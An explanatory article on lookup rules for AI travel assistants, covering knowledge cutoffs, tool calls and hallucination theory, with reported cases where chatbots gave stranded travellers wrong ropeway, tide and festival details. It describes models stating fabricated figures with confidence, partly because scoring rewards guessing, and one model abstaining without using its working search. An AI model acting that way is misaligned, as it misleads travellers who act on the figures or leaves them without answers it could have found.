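# When Travel Assistants Must Look Up Times, Prices and Weather Instead of Answering from Memory

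## The rule and the terms needed to understand it

Travel assistants built on AI language models often give exact figures, such as a departure time, a fare, a walking distance or tomorrow's temperature. Some of these figures come from a timetable or weather service that the assistant has just consulted. Others come from the model's training, which may have ended a year earlier. A *lookup rule*, which some developers call a grounding requirement, is an instruction to state certain figures only if they come from a tool or from text already in the conversation.

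In an invented example, a traveller is having dinner in Brackenford, a small town at the end of a branch line, on the evening of Saturday, December 5, 2026, and asks an assistant when the last train back to the city leaves. The assistant might reply, "The last train leaves Brackenford at 22:47." Or it might say, "The last train tonight leaves Brackenford at 21:52, according to the railway's timetable for December 5, checked at 18:10." It could also search, fail to find the time and say, "The railway's timetable did not load, so I can't give you a current time. The departure board at the station will show the last train."

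Suppose the railway dropped its 22:47 service in November. The traveller who reads "22:47" in the assistant's answer stays at dinner, expecting to catch that train, and has to spend the night in Brackenford. *Incident 1635* in the AI Incident Database describes a more serious case, in which a couple was reportedly stranded on a Japanese mountain because of a wrong closing time.

### Where 22:47 comes from

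A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time computing what is likely to come next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, called "weights", whenever its output is wrong. In a second stage, post-training, developers reward the outputs they prefer. Facts enter the weights as a side effect of training the model to predict text. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of the company's Claude models, calls this stored knowledge parametric memory.

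A *recalled figure* is a number, time or name that the model produces from what it learned in training. The flat "22:47" is one, because the assistant consulted nothing to write it. A sentence that begins "The last train leaves Brackenford at" needs a time of day to complete it, and the model can supply one whether or not its training text included the Brackenford timetable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling, which follows patterns that a model can learn, with arbitrary and rarely mentioned facts such as a pet's birthday, which no pattern predicts. The time of the last departure from a minor branch line is much more like the birthday than like spelling.

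If the railway ran a 22:47 train until November, the assistant correctly remembered an old timetable. If no such train ever ran, 22:47 is a *fabricated figure*, which is a specific value that appears in no source the assistant consulted and is not a correct memory. (Plausible false output like this is usually called "hallucination".) The traveller is stuck either way, but the two errors need different remedies. Newer training data would help with the old timetable but would not necessarily stop the assistant from inventing times. In October 2026 Anthropic (2026) published results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on factual questions in 41 subjects, with no lookup allowed. The model gave more correct answers than its predecessor, and slightly more wrong ones.

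A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data no longer informs it reliably. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed June 2026 as the cutoff for all four Claude models then current, so none of them would contain a timetable that the Brackenford railway published in November. Assistants also run on older models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists January 2026 as both that model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" and its "training data cutoff". The company released the model on June 9, 2026, more than four months after the cutoff, and will not retire it before June 9, 2027, so a travel company could still be using it more than sixteen months after the cutoff.

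A model's knowledge can be older than its published cutoff date suggests. *Dated Data* (2024) compared advertised cutoffs with what models had learned from particular sources and found large differences, partly because a snapshot of the web contains many pages much older than the snapshot. Asking the assistant for its cutoff does not resolve this, because its answer can differ from the developer's. For Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists January 2025 as the developer's date and April 2024 as the model's own answer.

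### How 21:52 gets into the reply

A model by itself has no connection to any railway. The product around it provides that connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this distinction by describing GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

The link between the two is the *tool call*, the model's request for information from an outside service, such as a timetable, fare, map, weather or web search. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own. It writes a structured request, and other software carries it out and returns the result to the conversation.

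The weather example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* includes all the steps of a lookup. A developer describes a tool named "get_weather", which needs a location, and a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model outputs a request containing the tool's name and the location. The developer's program performs the lookup, gets "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", adds this result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model writes its answer to the user only after receiving the result. For the train from Brackenford, the tool would be a timetable search, and the request would contain a station and a date.

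The *context* is all the text the model has when it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far and tool results. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the large body of text used in training, and gives the limit for several recent models as a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Part of the context is the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the company running the assistant supplies before the user types anything. This is the natural place for a lookup rule.

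A *looked-up figure* is a number, time or name taken from a tool's result or from text supplied in the conversation. If the traveller had pasted in the railway's email with the evening departures, "21:52" would count as looked up even though the assistant made no tool call.

The definition concerns where a figure came from, so a looked-up figure can still be wrong if the page is old or the source is poor. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports an evaluation of a government-funded service that answered questions about the EU before a referendum. Experts objected to a source in over a third of the answers that used web search, nearly always because they found the source unreliable or irrelevant. Some of these answers were still well written and on topic.

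### Why the two look alike on the screen

The model writes "22:47" and "21:52" by the same process, one piece of text after another, and the digits don't show whether they came from the weights or from the context. A precise time may still not have been looked up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that bluffs tend to be overconfident and specific. It reports that a leading open-source model, asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The traveller in Brackenford would have been on guard if the model had written "sometime after ten", but "22:47" looks as if it came from a timetable.

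A source line such as "checked at 18:10" helps, though the model writes that line too. Links are better evidence, but replies don't provide them for every claim that was looked up. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, ran further tests on the companies' models, and traced the claims in searched replies back to web pages. At least 15 to 20 percent of the claims matched no page that the search had returned. These claims presumably came from the model's memory, and they scored lowest for factual accuracy, at 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims that ChatGPT supported with an adjacent citation. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 percent of claims rested on pages that the search had found but the reply did not cite. A fare recalled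 from memory can therefore appear among linked claims, and a fare that was looked up can lack a link.

A traveller also cannot assume that the assistant searched. When Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Anthropic tells users that Claude is more likely to search and check at a higher "effort" setting and to answer directly at a lower one.

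In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers, one of them objectively better, and asked which was more trustworthy. Explanations, such as a note on sources, steered people towards the better answer, but clarity, actionability and their existing beliefs also swayed them. A bare "22:47" is clear and actionable, so readers may trust it even when it is wrong.

### Which figures the rule covers

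Here, "figures" means times, fares and fees, distances, weather and station names. Station names are included, even though they aren't numbers, because a town may have two stations and the traveller has to choose one.

These figures go out of date at different rates. A *live quantity* is a value that someone sets or measures close to the moment of asking, such as a fare, a delay or a forecast. Training data cannot contain tomorrow's forecast, however recent the cutoff. A scheduled departure time may stay the same for months and then change overnight. The distance from the restaurant to the station hardly changes, but the model may never have learned it correctly.

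Tools exist for most of this information. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TravelBench, a test of travel assistants built from real queries to Amap, Alibaba's map service. Its ten tools include train search, flight search, route planning on foot and by other means, current weather, a forecast for several days and a place search that returns opening hours. None is dedicated to fees for luggage or for changing a ticket, so an assistant would have to find those through general web search.

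### Three strengths of the rule

In its strict form, the rule allows no such figure unless a tool or the context supplies it. *VeriTrip* (2026), another benchmark, gives its travel-planning agents this strict form of the rule. The main reason for strictness is that nothing about a recalled figure shows whether it is still right, so it is safest to use none. Strictness also makes compliance easy to check, because an auditor can compare each figure in a reply with the tool results and the rest of the context.

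The conditional form of the rule requires the assistant to look up any fact that changes or that would have serious consequences if wrong, and lets it answer the rest from memory. The main reason for not looking everything up is that every tool call takes time and often money, which is not worthwhile for a fact that has not changed in decades. The need for a fresh value depends on how quickly the fact changes. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) gives the examples of a stock price, which may go stale within seconds or minutes, and a list of UN member nations, which may stay accurate for a year.

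The permissive form lets the assistant give a figure from memory if it presents it as a *labelled estimate*, a value the assistant says is approximate and unchecked. The main reason is that many travel questions do not need an exact value. Someone choosing between towns for a trip next spring wants to know whether trains run in the evening, and "probably until ten or so, not checked" is enough for that.

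All three forms forbid stating "22:47" without qualification. The strict form forbids it because no source supplied the time, the conditional form because last trains change and missing one has serious consequences, and the permissive form because the time isn't labelled as unchecked. The forms differ on questions that usually matter less, such as how far the restaurant is from the station. The strict form requires the assistant to use a map tool, while the permissive form accepts "roughly ten minutes on foot, not checked". Under the conditional form, the answer depends on how much an error would matter, and here it would matter a lot because the last train leaves in a quarter of an hour.

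### Lookup first, refusal second

The rule requires the assistant to look up the answer, not to refuse the question. The assistant calls the tool and, if the result contains the departure, states the departure and the day it applies to. *Abstention*, which means saying that the figure could not be established instead of supplying one, is appropriate only when the lookup fails. An assistant whose timetable search broke down can properly reply, "There is no current time to give you." The same reply is a failure if the assistant had a working search and never used it, though a less dangerous one than answering "22:47" from memory.

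Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) observed this failure in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* They gave five commercial models web search and multiple-choice questions about news from November 2025, after the models' training had ended as far as the researchers could tell. Mistral Small did not search on 152 of 191 questions, and on 90 of those it chose "not enough information". When it searched, it answered 38 of 39 questions correctly. The system prompt told the model to search only for current information or obscure facts, so other wording might have produced more searches. Still, most of the abstentions were probably avoidable, and the researchers counted an abstention without a search against the model.

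Abstaining more often reduces errors but does not produce more correct answers. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52 percent of the time and was wrong 26 percent of the time. The older o4-mini declined 1 percent of the time and was wrong 75 percent of the time. They answered correctly at almost the same rate, 22 and 24 percent. The more cautious model would avoid giving the traveller in Brackenford most of the wrong train times, but finding the 21:52 requires a working timetable search.

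## What has happened to travellers who acted on wrong figures

The train from Brackenford is a made-up example, but wrong times from ChatGPT have stranded real travellers. In 2025 a couple missed the last ropeway down a Japanese mountain, and the tide cut off two walkers on a Welsh island. In September 2026 coachloads of visitors arrived in a Romanian village for a festival that was not taking place. The rescue of two hikers near Vancouver in April 2025 is a weaker case because the rescuers blamed both ChatGPT and a map app.

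### The last ropeway down Mount Misen

*AI is sending people to places that don't exist*, a BBC Travel article reposted by News Express, includes an account from Dana Yao, who runs a blog about travelling in Japan. She and her husband used ChatGPT to plan a hike up Mount Misen, on the island of Itsukushima. They meant to watch the sunset from the summit and then take the ropeway (a cable car) down. ChatGPT told them to set off at 15:00, which they did, and that the last ropeway was at 17:30. When they were ready to leave, the ropeway had already closed, and they were "stuck at the mountain top," Yao said.

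The plan depended on the ropeway running until 17:30. If the couple had known at 15:00 that it closed earlier, they could have hurried, given up the sunset or chosen another day. They found out at the top, when the only other way down was presumably to walk the footpath around nightfall.

It is unclear from Yao's words whether 17:30 was an old closing time or had never been right. The size of the error is also uncertain. According to the AI Incident Database entry, the ropeway had closed by the time the couple reached the summit, which would mean it closed earlier than one can conclude from Yao's words alone.

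The BBC article, in QOSHE's copy (2025), also describes an invented place. Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, who runs a trekking company in Peru, overheard two tourists in a rural town planning to hike by themselves to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". They showed him a screenshot with a vivid description of the canyon, which does not exist. Some invented places are harmless because nobody would believe in them, such as the Eiffel Tower in Beijing that the travel assistant Layla briefly told users about in 2024, according to News Express' repost. But a canyon in the Andes and a last ropeway at 17:30 are both believable, so it takes somebody with local knowledge to recognise the error.

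### Low tide at Sully Island

A causeway joins Sully Island to the Welsh mainland near Barry, and the sea covers it as the tide comes in. Two walkers crossed it on October 14, 2025, according to Upworthy's *ChatGPT told hikers to cross the river at high tide*. One of them had asked ChatGPT when low tide was. "It said 9:30 am," he told WalesOnline, as quoted in Briefly's *Two People Almost Drown After Asking ChatGPT When Low Tide Was*. On the way back he found the crossing "literally completely different". Gordon Hadfield, who owns a restaurant on the shore, shouted at them through a megaphone to turn back, and the coastguard rescued them.

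Some retellings get details wrong. Upworthy calls the sea a river in its headline, and Briefly calls the walkers swimmers. The claim that ChatGPT gave the pair the wrong tide times is better supported, because it rests on the walker's own words and on Grice's report for BBC Wales, *Planning a festive swim?* The Maritime and Coastguard Agency has since warned people not to rely on AI tools when planning outdoor activities.

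The walker did not give the true time of low tide, but his description fits a tide that had turned before 9:30. The tidal range in the region is roughly 50 feet, according to Briefly. The sea takes about six hours to rise from low to high water, so it rises about eight feet an hour on average, or four feet in half an hour. The RNLI, the charity that runs Britain's lifeboats, warns that the channel at Sully Island acts like a funnel. Water that looks calm can run through it at 7 knots, about 8 miles an hour, which is fast enough to knock over someone standing in it to mid-calf.

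A correct time might not have been enough to keep the walkers safe. Bro Radio's *Sully Island visitors caught out by high tide* reports that a lifeboat had to fetch two women and their dogs from the same island. Bill Kitchen, who manages lifeboat operations at Barry Dock, said that the two "did everything we would usually advise", but the height of that day's tide caught them out. An assistant that looked up the time of low water but left out the height would have given them a correct but incomplete answer. Tides were also cutting people off long before they could ask a chatbot. The RNLI recorded more than 1,500 incidents of groups being cut off around the UK in the five years to October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release.

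The RNLI tells visitors to Sully Island to check the traffic lights at the crossing before they walk over.

### A festival in Jurilovca

Jurilovca, a village in Tulcea County in eastern Romania, is known for its festival of *borș lipovenesc*, a fish soup. The town hall counted 157,000 people there over one weekend in September 2024, according to Romania Atractiva's *Lipovenesc Borscht Festival from Jurilovca 2025* (2025). Europa FM's *Tulcea* (2026) reported that the town hall did not hold the festival in 2026 and spent the money on other needs. Visitors still came on the weekend of September 5 and 6.

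Reports of the crowd's size range from hundreds to thousands. Digi24's *Primarul din Jurilovca explică ce a făcut când s-a trezit cu turiștii* (2026) reports between 10 and 15 coaches. These would carry perhaps 500 to 750 people, so "thousands" can be right only if most visitors came by car.

Travel agencies also spread the mistake, probably before ChatGPT did. According to the mayor, Eugen Ion, quoted in Brumă's *Peste 10 autocare pline turiști au ajuns la un festival* (2026), agencies had been advertising trips to the festival on social media since the start of the summer, with dates ranging from late August to mid-September. None had phoned the town hall, which organises the event. When the town hall objected, some agencies apologised and some cancelled their trips. Others insisted that the festival was on, pointing to the internet and, according to Népszava's *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy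 halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026), to AI. Several visitors told the mayor that ChatGPT had confirmed, when they asked, that the festival would take place.

Ion then asked ChatGPT himself, but reports differ on what it answered. *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival* (Tescan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the answer was "this weekend". Europa FM reported that ChatGPT had given September 4 and 5, 2025, and described these as the dates of the previous year's festival. They can't have been the planned dates, because Romania Atractiva's listing has September 6 and 7, a weekend, while September 4 and 5 were a Thursday and Friday. The festival may not even have taken place in 2025, since Adevărul's *Peste 10 autocare cu turiști au ajuns la Jurilovca pentru un festival* (2026) reports that it was suspended that year because of budget cuts. ChatGPT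 may have mixed an old edition with the coming weekend, or the reports may have garbled its answer.

Looking up the date might not have helped much here. A web search in August 2026 could have returned the agencies' posters and listings for earlier editions, but accounts differ on whether there was a cancellation to find. Europa FM and Adevărul reported that the local authorities had announced that there would be no festival. Ion said that the town hall had not announced a festival, so there wasn't one. If he is right, an assistant would have had to notice that the organiser's announcement was missing, which is harder than reading a date off a page. A phone call to the town hall would have confirmed whether the festival was taking place.

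OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. Its summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, attributes the incident to ChatGPT "and other AI systems" and omits the travel agencies and the posters. Anyone who counts incidents from summaries like this one will overstate how much harm came from AI alone.

The visitors lost a festival and kept their weekend. According to Digi24, they stayed in Jurilovca although there was no festival.

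### Snow on Unnecessary Mountain

In April 2025, two hikers who had planned their trip with ChatGPT and Google Maps needed help on the Unnecessary Mountain trail, north of Vancouver. They were wearing flat-soled sneakers and had lost their footing in snow on the way down. Brent Calkin, the leader of Lions Bay Search and Rescue, told the Vancouver Sun that volunteers asked for the hikers' boot sizes and carried up boots and ski poles (quoted in Landymore, *Wrong Trail*). The team warned that such tools "are not always best for backcountry navigation" (Squamish Reporter, *Lions Bay SAR warns against using ChatGPT after rescue*, 2025).

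This is much weaker evidence than the ropeway or tide cases. The team's warning doesn't quote ChatGPT's answer, so there is no figure to check. ChatGPT may have described the trail correctly but not mentioned snow. A lookup rule might not prevent that, because it doesn't require an assistant to mention conditions the user didn't ask about.

Google Maps has misled hikers near Lions Bay even with no chatbot involved. The Narwhal describes a group who set out on an 18-kilometre route from Cypress Mountain over the West Lion peak. Google Maps estimated 5 hours and 13 minutes. The route climbs more than 1,300 metres, with scrambling and loose rock, and takes 8 to 14 hours, so the estimate was a third to almost two-thirds too short. Rescuers had to bring these hikers down too. An assistant that repeated the Google Maps estimate would have followed the strictest lookup rule and still given the hikers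 a wrong time.

### What made the errors costly

If ChatGPT tells a tourist that a museum charges €12 when the price is really €16, the tourist finds out at the ticket desk and either pays the extra €4 or goes somewhere else. The error is large, at 25 percent of the true price, but it costs the tourist almost nothing because they discover it before committing to anything and can't lose more than the difference in price.

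The couple on Mount Misen discovered the error too late to do anything about it, because they could not learn the real closing time on the walk up. Likewise, the causeway was passable when the walkers went out, so they had no reason to doubt the 9:30 time. In both cases the outward trip went well, but the way back was no longer available. A wrong museum fee would cause similar trouble only if the journey to the museum were long and the tourist had brought exactly €12 in cash.

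The direction of an error matters as much as its size. The last train from Brackenford leaves at 21:52. A traveller told 21:22 waits half an hour on the platform, but one told 22:22, an equal error, misses the train and spends the night in Brackenford. Tide times are similar. Someone who expects low water too early finds the causeway still covered and has to wait, while someone who expects it too late crosses easily but has less time to return than they think. An assistant that is unsure of a last departure therefore can't make its guess safe by being right on average, because late errors do far more harm than early ones.

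The error is also worse when it concerns the last service. If trains run every half hour, a traveller who misses the 19:52 waits thirty minutes, but one who misses the last train at 21:52 needs a hotel room, which the town may not have. "When does the train leave?" can refer to either train, so a reader can't tell from the wording how serious a mistake would be.

Travellers who act on wrong figures have fewer options in remote places. The visitors to Jurilovca were in a village with roads and had their own coaches. The walkers at Sully Island were within earshot of a restaurant, which may have saved their lives. People stranded on a snowy mountain trail depend on volunteers who first have to climb to them.

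The travellers had time to check their figures, but only before they set out. The couple could have looked up the ropeway's hours that morning, and the agencies in Romania had all summer to make one call, but they already had an exact answer. By the time the walkers saw the water, the right tide table was no use to them. This is a practical reason for the assistant to look up a figure when it first gives it, since for many travellers nobody will check it later.

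A well-known visa case is similar, though visa rules aren't one of the five kinds of figure covered here. A traveller on his way to Chile was stopped because a chatbot had given him wrong information about the entry rules. Airlines check visas at the airport, and a traveller who first hears of the requirement there usually has no time to apply.

### How often this happens

We can't tell from these four incidents whether the error rate is high or very low, because we don't know how many travellers asked similar questions and got home. Newspapers and rescue teams hear from people stranded by a wrong time, but not from people whose ropeway ran exactly as ChatGPT had said, or who waited an extra ten minutes on a platform because of a wrong departure time.

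In 2024 the marketing agency SEO Travel checked AI-written itineraries for ten cities. It found errors in 90 percent of them, and 52 percent sent the reader somewhere outside its opening hours. Itineraries contain many facts, so most can have an error even when most of their facts are right. If an itinerary has twenty facts and each independently has an 11 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 90 percent. The errors in opening hours are more worrying for a traveller, since opening hours decide whether a visit is possible. Ten cities is a small sample, and developers have replaced the models of 2024 several times since.

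More recent measurements cover a wider range of questions. Amani and colleagues' study of searched replies, for instance, graded claims on every kind of subject, so its accuracy scores can't be converted into the chance that a given train time is wrong. Measuring that chance would require asking several current assistants the same few hundred questions about departures, fares and opening hours, with search on and off, and comparing each answer with the operator's own page on the same day.

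The on-off comparison matters because the accounts of these incidents do not establish whether ChatGPT had searched the web. If the 17:30 figure came from the model's memory, a lookup rule could have prevented the night on Mount Misen, but if it came from an outdated page, ChatGPT had already followed the rule and needed a better source. Memory is a plausible source of the error because the ChatGPT model that Amani and colleagues tested seldom searched. However, their prompts were not about ropeways, and the couple, who travelled in 2025, used an older model.

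The incidents also don't show that the travellers would have done better without AI. Hikers followed a Google Maps route over the West Lion that was estimated at five hours, and the two women with dogs got cut off after following the usual advice. The people who booked a coach to Jurilovca relied on a poster, not ChatGPT, and were still wrong. A printed guidebook could also have given 17:30 for the ropeway if the hours had changed after it went to press. The couple would at least have found a year of publication in the front, and could have wondered whether the hours were still current.

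## Why times, prices and weather recalled by a model go wrong

If the 17:30 closing time on Mount Misen came from ChatGPT's memory, it could have been wrong for several reasons. The ropeway may have closed at 17:30 until its operator changed the hours. The model may have produced a plausible time without ever having learned the hours. Or 17:30 may have been right for another season. Weather and fares recalled from memory can also be wrong because the correct value, such as tomorrow's temperature, did not exist when the developer trained the model.

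Newer training data would help with outdated hours, but it would help much less with a branch line that hardly any web pages mention, and it would not help at all with tomorrow's rain.

### Facts that changed after training

If a fact changes at a constant rate of λ times per year, the chance that it still holds after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.

Suppose a hypothetical departure time has a constant 40 percent chance of changing each year. The chance that it is unchanged after 18 months is 0.6^1.5, or about 46 percent. If the model originally learned 90 percent of such times correctly, an assistant answering from memory 18 months later would be right only about 42 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.46).

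An eighteen-month gap is realistic because companies keep using a model for a long time and many of the pages it learned from are old.

The constant rate is a simplification. Many railways change their timetables on set dates, so the risk rises in steps. If the departure can change only once a year, on the day the new timetable starts, then 18 months include one or two such days, and the chance that it is unchanged is 60 or 36 percent respectively. The rate can also depend on circumstances. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) gives the example of the leader of the Olympic medal table, which changes often during the Games and not at all between them. Similarly, a timetable can change daily during a strike.

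Training on newer text does not remove the older text. A model with a cutoff in June 2026 may have learned from the current timetable, the three before it and years of forum posts quoting all of them. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) summarises an earlier test, evolveQA, in which accuracy fell by 6 to 31 percent on facts that had changed over time. The models had learned the current answer and could pick it from a list, but they often gave an outdated one to an open question.

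A model's memory doesn't have a single date either. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked models for the most recent instance of 18 recurring events, such as the Summer Olympics, and worked out which year each answer implied. No model's answers were all consistent with a single year. So if a model recalls two fares in one reply, one could be from this year and the other from three years ago.

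### Facts too rare to be learned

A model can misstate a departure time that has never changed if that time rarely appeared in its training data. OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* links such errors to the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

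The argument builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large body of text occur only once, roughly a fifth of those in the next batch will be new. Pretraining teaches the model to imitate text, so it will state birthdays it has not seen about as often as new text does. It has no information about these birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

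In the paper's simplified setting, the following holds with at least 99 percent probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. For birthdays W is 364, so 2/W is about half a percentage point. With a billion training examples, the next term is also about half a point. A singleton rate of 20 percent then implies an error rate of at least 19 percent for a perfectly calibrated model. For a departure time to the minute, W is 1,439, so 2/W is even smaller.

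The theorem extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the 2025 paper, contrasts birthdays with country capitals, which models rarely get wrong because the training data repeats them. The time of a small town's last train may appear on only one page of the railway's website, or only behind a search form, in which case the training data probably doesn't include it.

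But timetables are more regular than birthdays. The theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, while trains often leave at the same minute of every hour. A model that has learned 18:52 and 19:52 could infer 20:52 without having seen it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) calls facts that follow from rules like this systematic rather than arbitrary. The hourly pattern makes recalled daytime departures more reliable than the theorem suggests. However, the model can't infer from it when the trains stop for the night, so the last departure remains an arbitrary fact.

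### Why the model answers anyway

Rarity explains why a model doesn't know the time of the last train, but not why the assistant writes "22:47" instead of "I don't know", which developers could teach it to write in post-training. OpenAI's paper attributes this to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If 22:47 has a 10 percent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who choose between models by their scores on such tests will tend to choose the ones that guess.

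*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an experiment in which GPT-5 answered each factual question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Its wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 percent of all questions, while its correct answers fell from 49 to 42 percent. A traveller is much better off with this method, but a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it.

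The paper's remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence required. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. When t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so giving the departure time that is right 42 percent of the time scores an average of 0.42 − 0.58 × 3, or −1.32. The model should abstain or, better, look the time up.

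A finished product can still avoid wrong figures. The 2025 paper points out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". A travel assistant with a timetable tool and a strict lookup rule comes close to that design.

### Objections and later tests

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between rarity and error by training very simple language models on facts about films and varying the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100 percent, false statements rose from almost none to about half of the output. The direction matched the theory, though the slope was only about one half. In further tests, including some on larger language models, repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples reduced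 false statements by up to 40 percent. This remedy is doubtful for timetables, because repetition would also strengthen the memory of a departure time that the railway later changes.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that models often store rare facts but fail to retrieve them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning before they answered, they could not recall 25 to 33 percent of them across differently worded questions. Storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored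 but could not recall directly.

That probably isn't true of train times, so longer reasoning probably can't replace looking them up. The researchers deliberately chose facts that do not change, from a source that developers are likely to favour in training. A branch-line timetable changes and is much more obscure, so its times are more likely to be missing from the model altogether.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers has had mixed results. Kalai and colleagues tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the models abstained more often as the required confidence rose. But at 75 and 90 percent, all four gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored better by abstaining every time. The researchers also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

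Smaller models did worse in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the required confidence was 75 percent, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50 to 90 percent changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The abstentions depended on the offered phrase rather than the required confidence. Commercial assistants mostly run on larger models, which did react to the threshold in the tests by Kalai and colleagues, but neither result suggests that "answer only if you are 90 percent sure" would work as written.

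Models also differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 difficult questions without tools, with instructions to answer only if confident. GPT-5 answered 39 percent correctly and gave wrong answers to 81 percent of the rest, or about half of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 percent of all questions correctly, but only about 22 percent incorrectly. As the researchers suggest, a model like Haiku may suit a product with search, because it leaves more of the questions it can't answer to the tool.

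### Values that depend on the date, the season or the ticket

Suppose a ropeway has closed at 17:30 in summer and 16:30 in winter for the past ten years, and hundreds of web pages in a model's training data give these times. The model can still tell a winter visitor 17:30. Because most people visit and write about the ropeway in summer, 80 percent of the pages give only the summer time and the rest give only the winter time. A model that reproduces the two times in those proportions, whatever the season, is right for 80 percent of summer visitors and 20 percent of winter visitors. More training data with the same proportions would not change this.

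Fares have even more variants. On an invented line, a ticket costs €14 at peak times, €9 off-peak and €6 if booked a week ahead for a single train. A model might answer "€6, valid on any train", which combines the price of the advance ticket with the conditions of the €14 one. A traveller who checks the price will find €6 on the railway's website and may conclude that the whole answer is right.

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, found that storing several versions of a fact does not enable a model to choose between them. They trained additions to a small model on dated facts that later changed, such as a person's preferred city, and supplied the current time as a set of numbers. They asked the same question for a time before the change and a time after it. The model answered none of 62 such pairs correctly, but it answered all 62 when a search step put the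 dated records into its context instead. An earlier version had recalled 92 of 100 stored facts, so the difficulty was selecting the valid one. The model had 3 billion parameters and an experimental form of memory, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about commercial assistants.

Travellers can reduce the risk of a wrong answer by naming the date and the type of ticket. This helps only if the model has learned which value belongs to which date or ticket, and the reply won't show whether it has.

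### Quantities with no fixed value

Tomorrow's temperature, the current delay on a line and the fare an airline will quote in ten minutes are live quantities, so a model could not recall them even with a perfect memory of its training text. The decay formula gives a fare with an even chance of changing each day less than a 1 percent chance of staying the same for a week.

The model can supply a typical value instead. If a city's daily highs in July follow a bell curve with an average of 25°C and a standard deviation of 4 degrees, "25°C tomorrow" will be within two degrees of the actual high on about 38 percent of days. The average is good enough for deciding in spring what to pack, but not for deciding tonight whether to hike tomorrow. Similarly, "usually between €40 and €60" may fairly summarize the fares in the model's training data, but that data can't establish that a ticket will cost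 €47 on Friday.

### The five kinds of figure

Most kinds of travel figure are open to more than one of these errors.

| Figure | How fast it changes | Can it be calculated? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times | Timetables and opening hours over months, often on set dates; delays within minutes | Partly: an hourly pattern gives daytime departures but not the last one | A last train from an old timetable, or summer hours given in winter |
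| Fares and fees | Fixed prices perhaps once a year; demand-based fares within hours or minutes | Only from the current price list and all its conditions | The price of one ticket with the conditions of another |
| Distances | Hardly at all, apart from closures and new routes | Straight line: yes, from accurate coordinates. Road or footpath: only with a map | A straight-line distance converted into a walking time |
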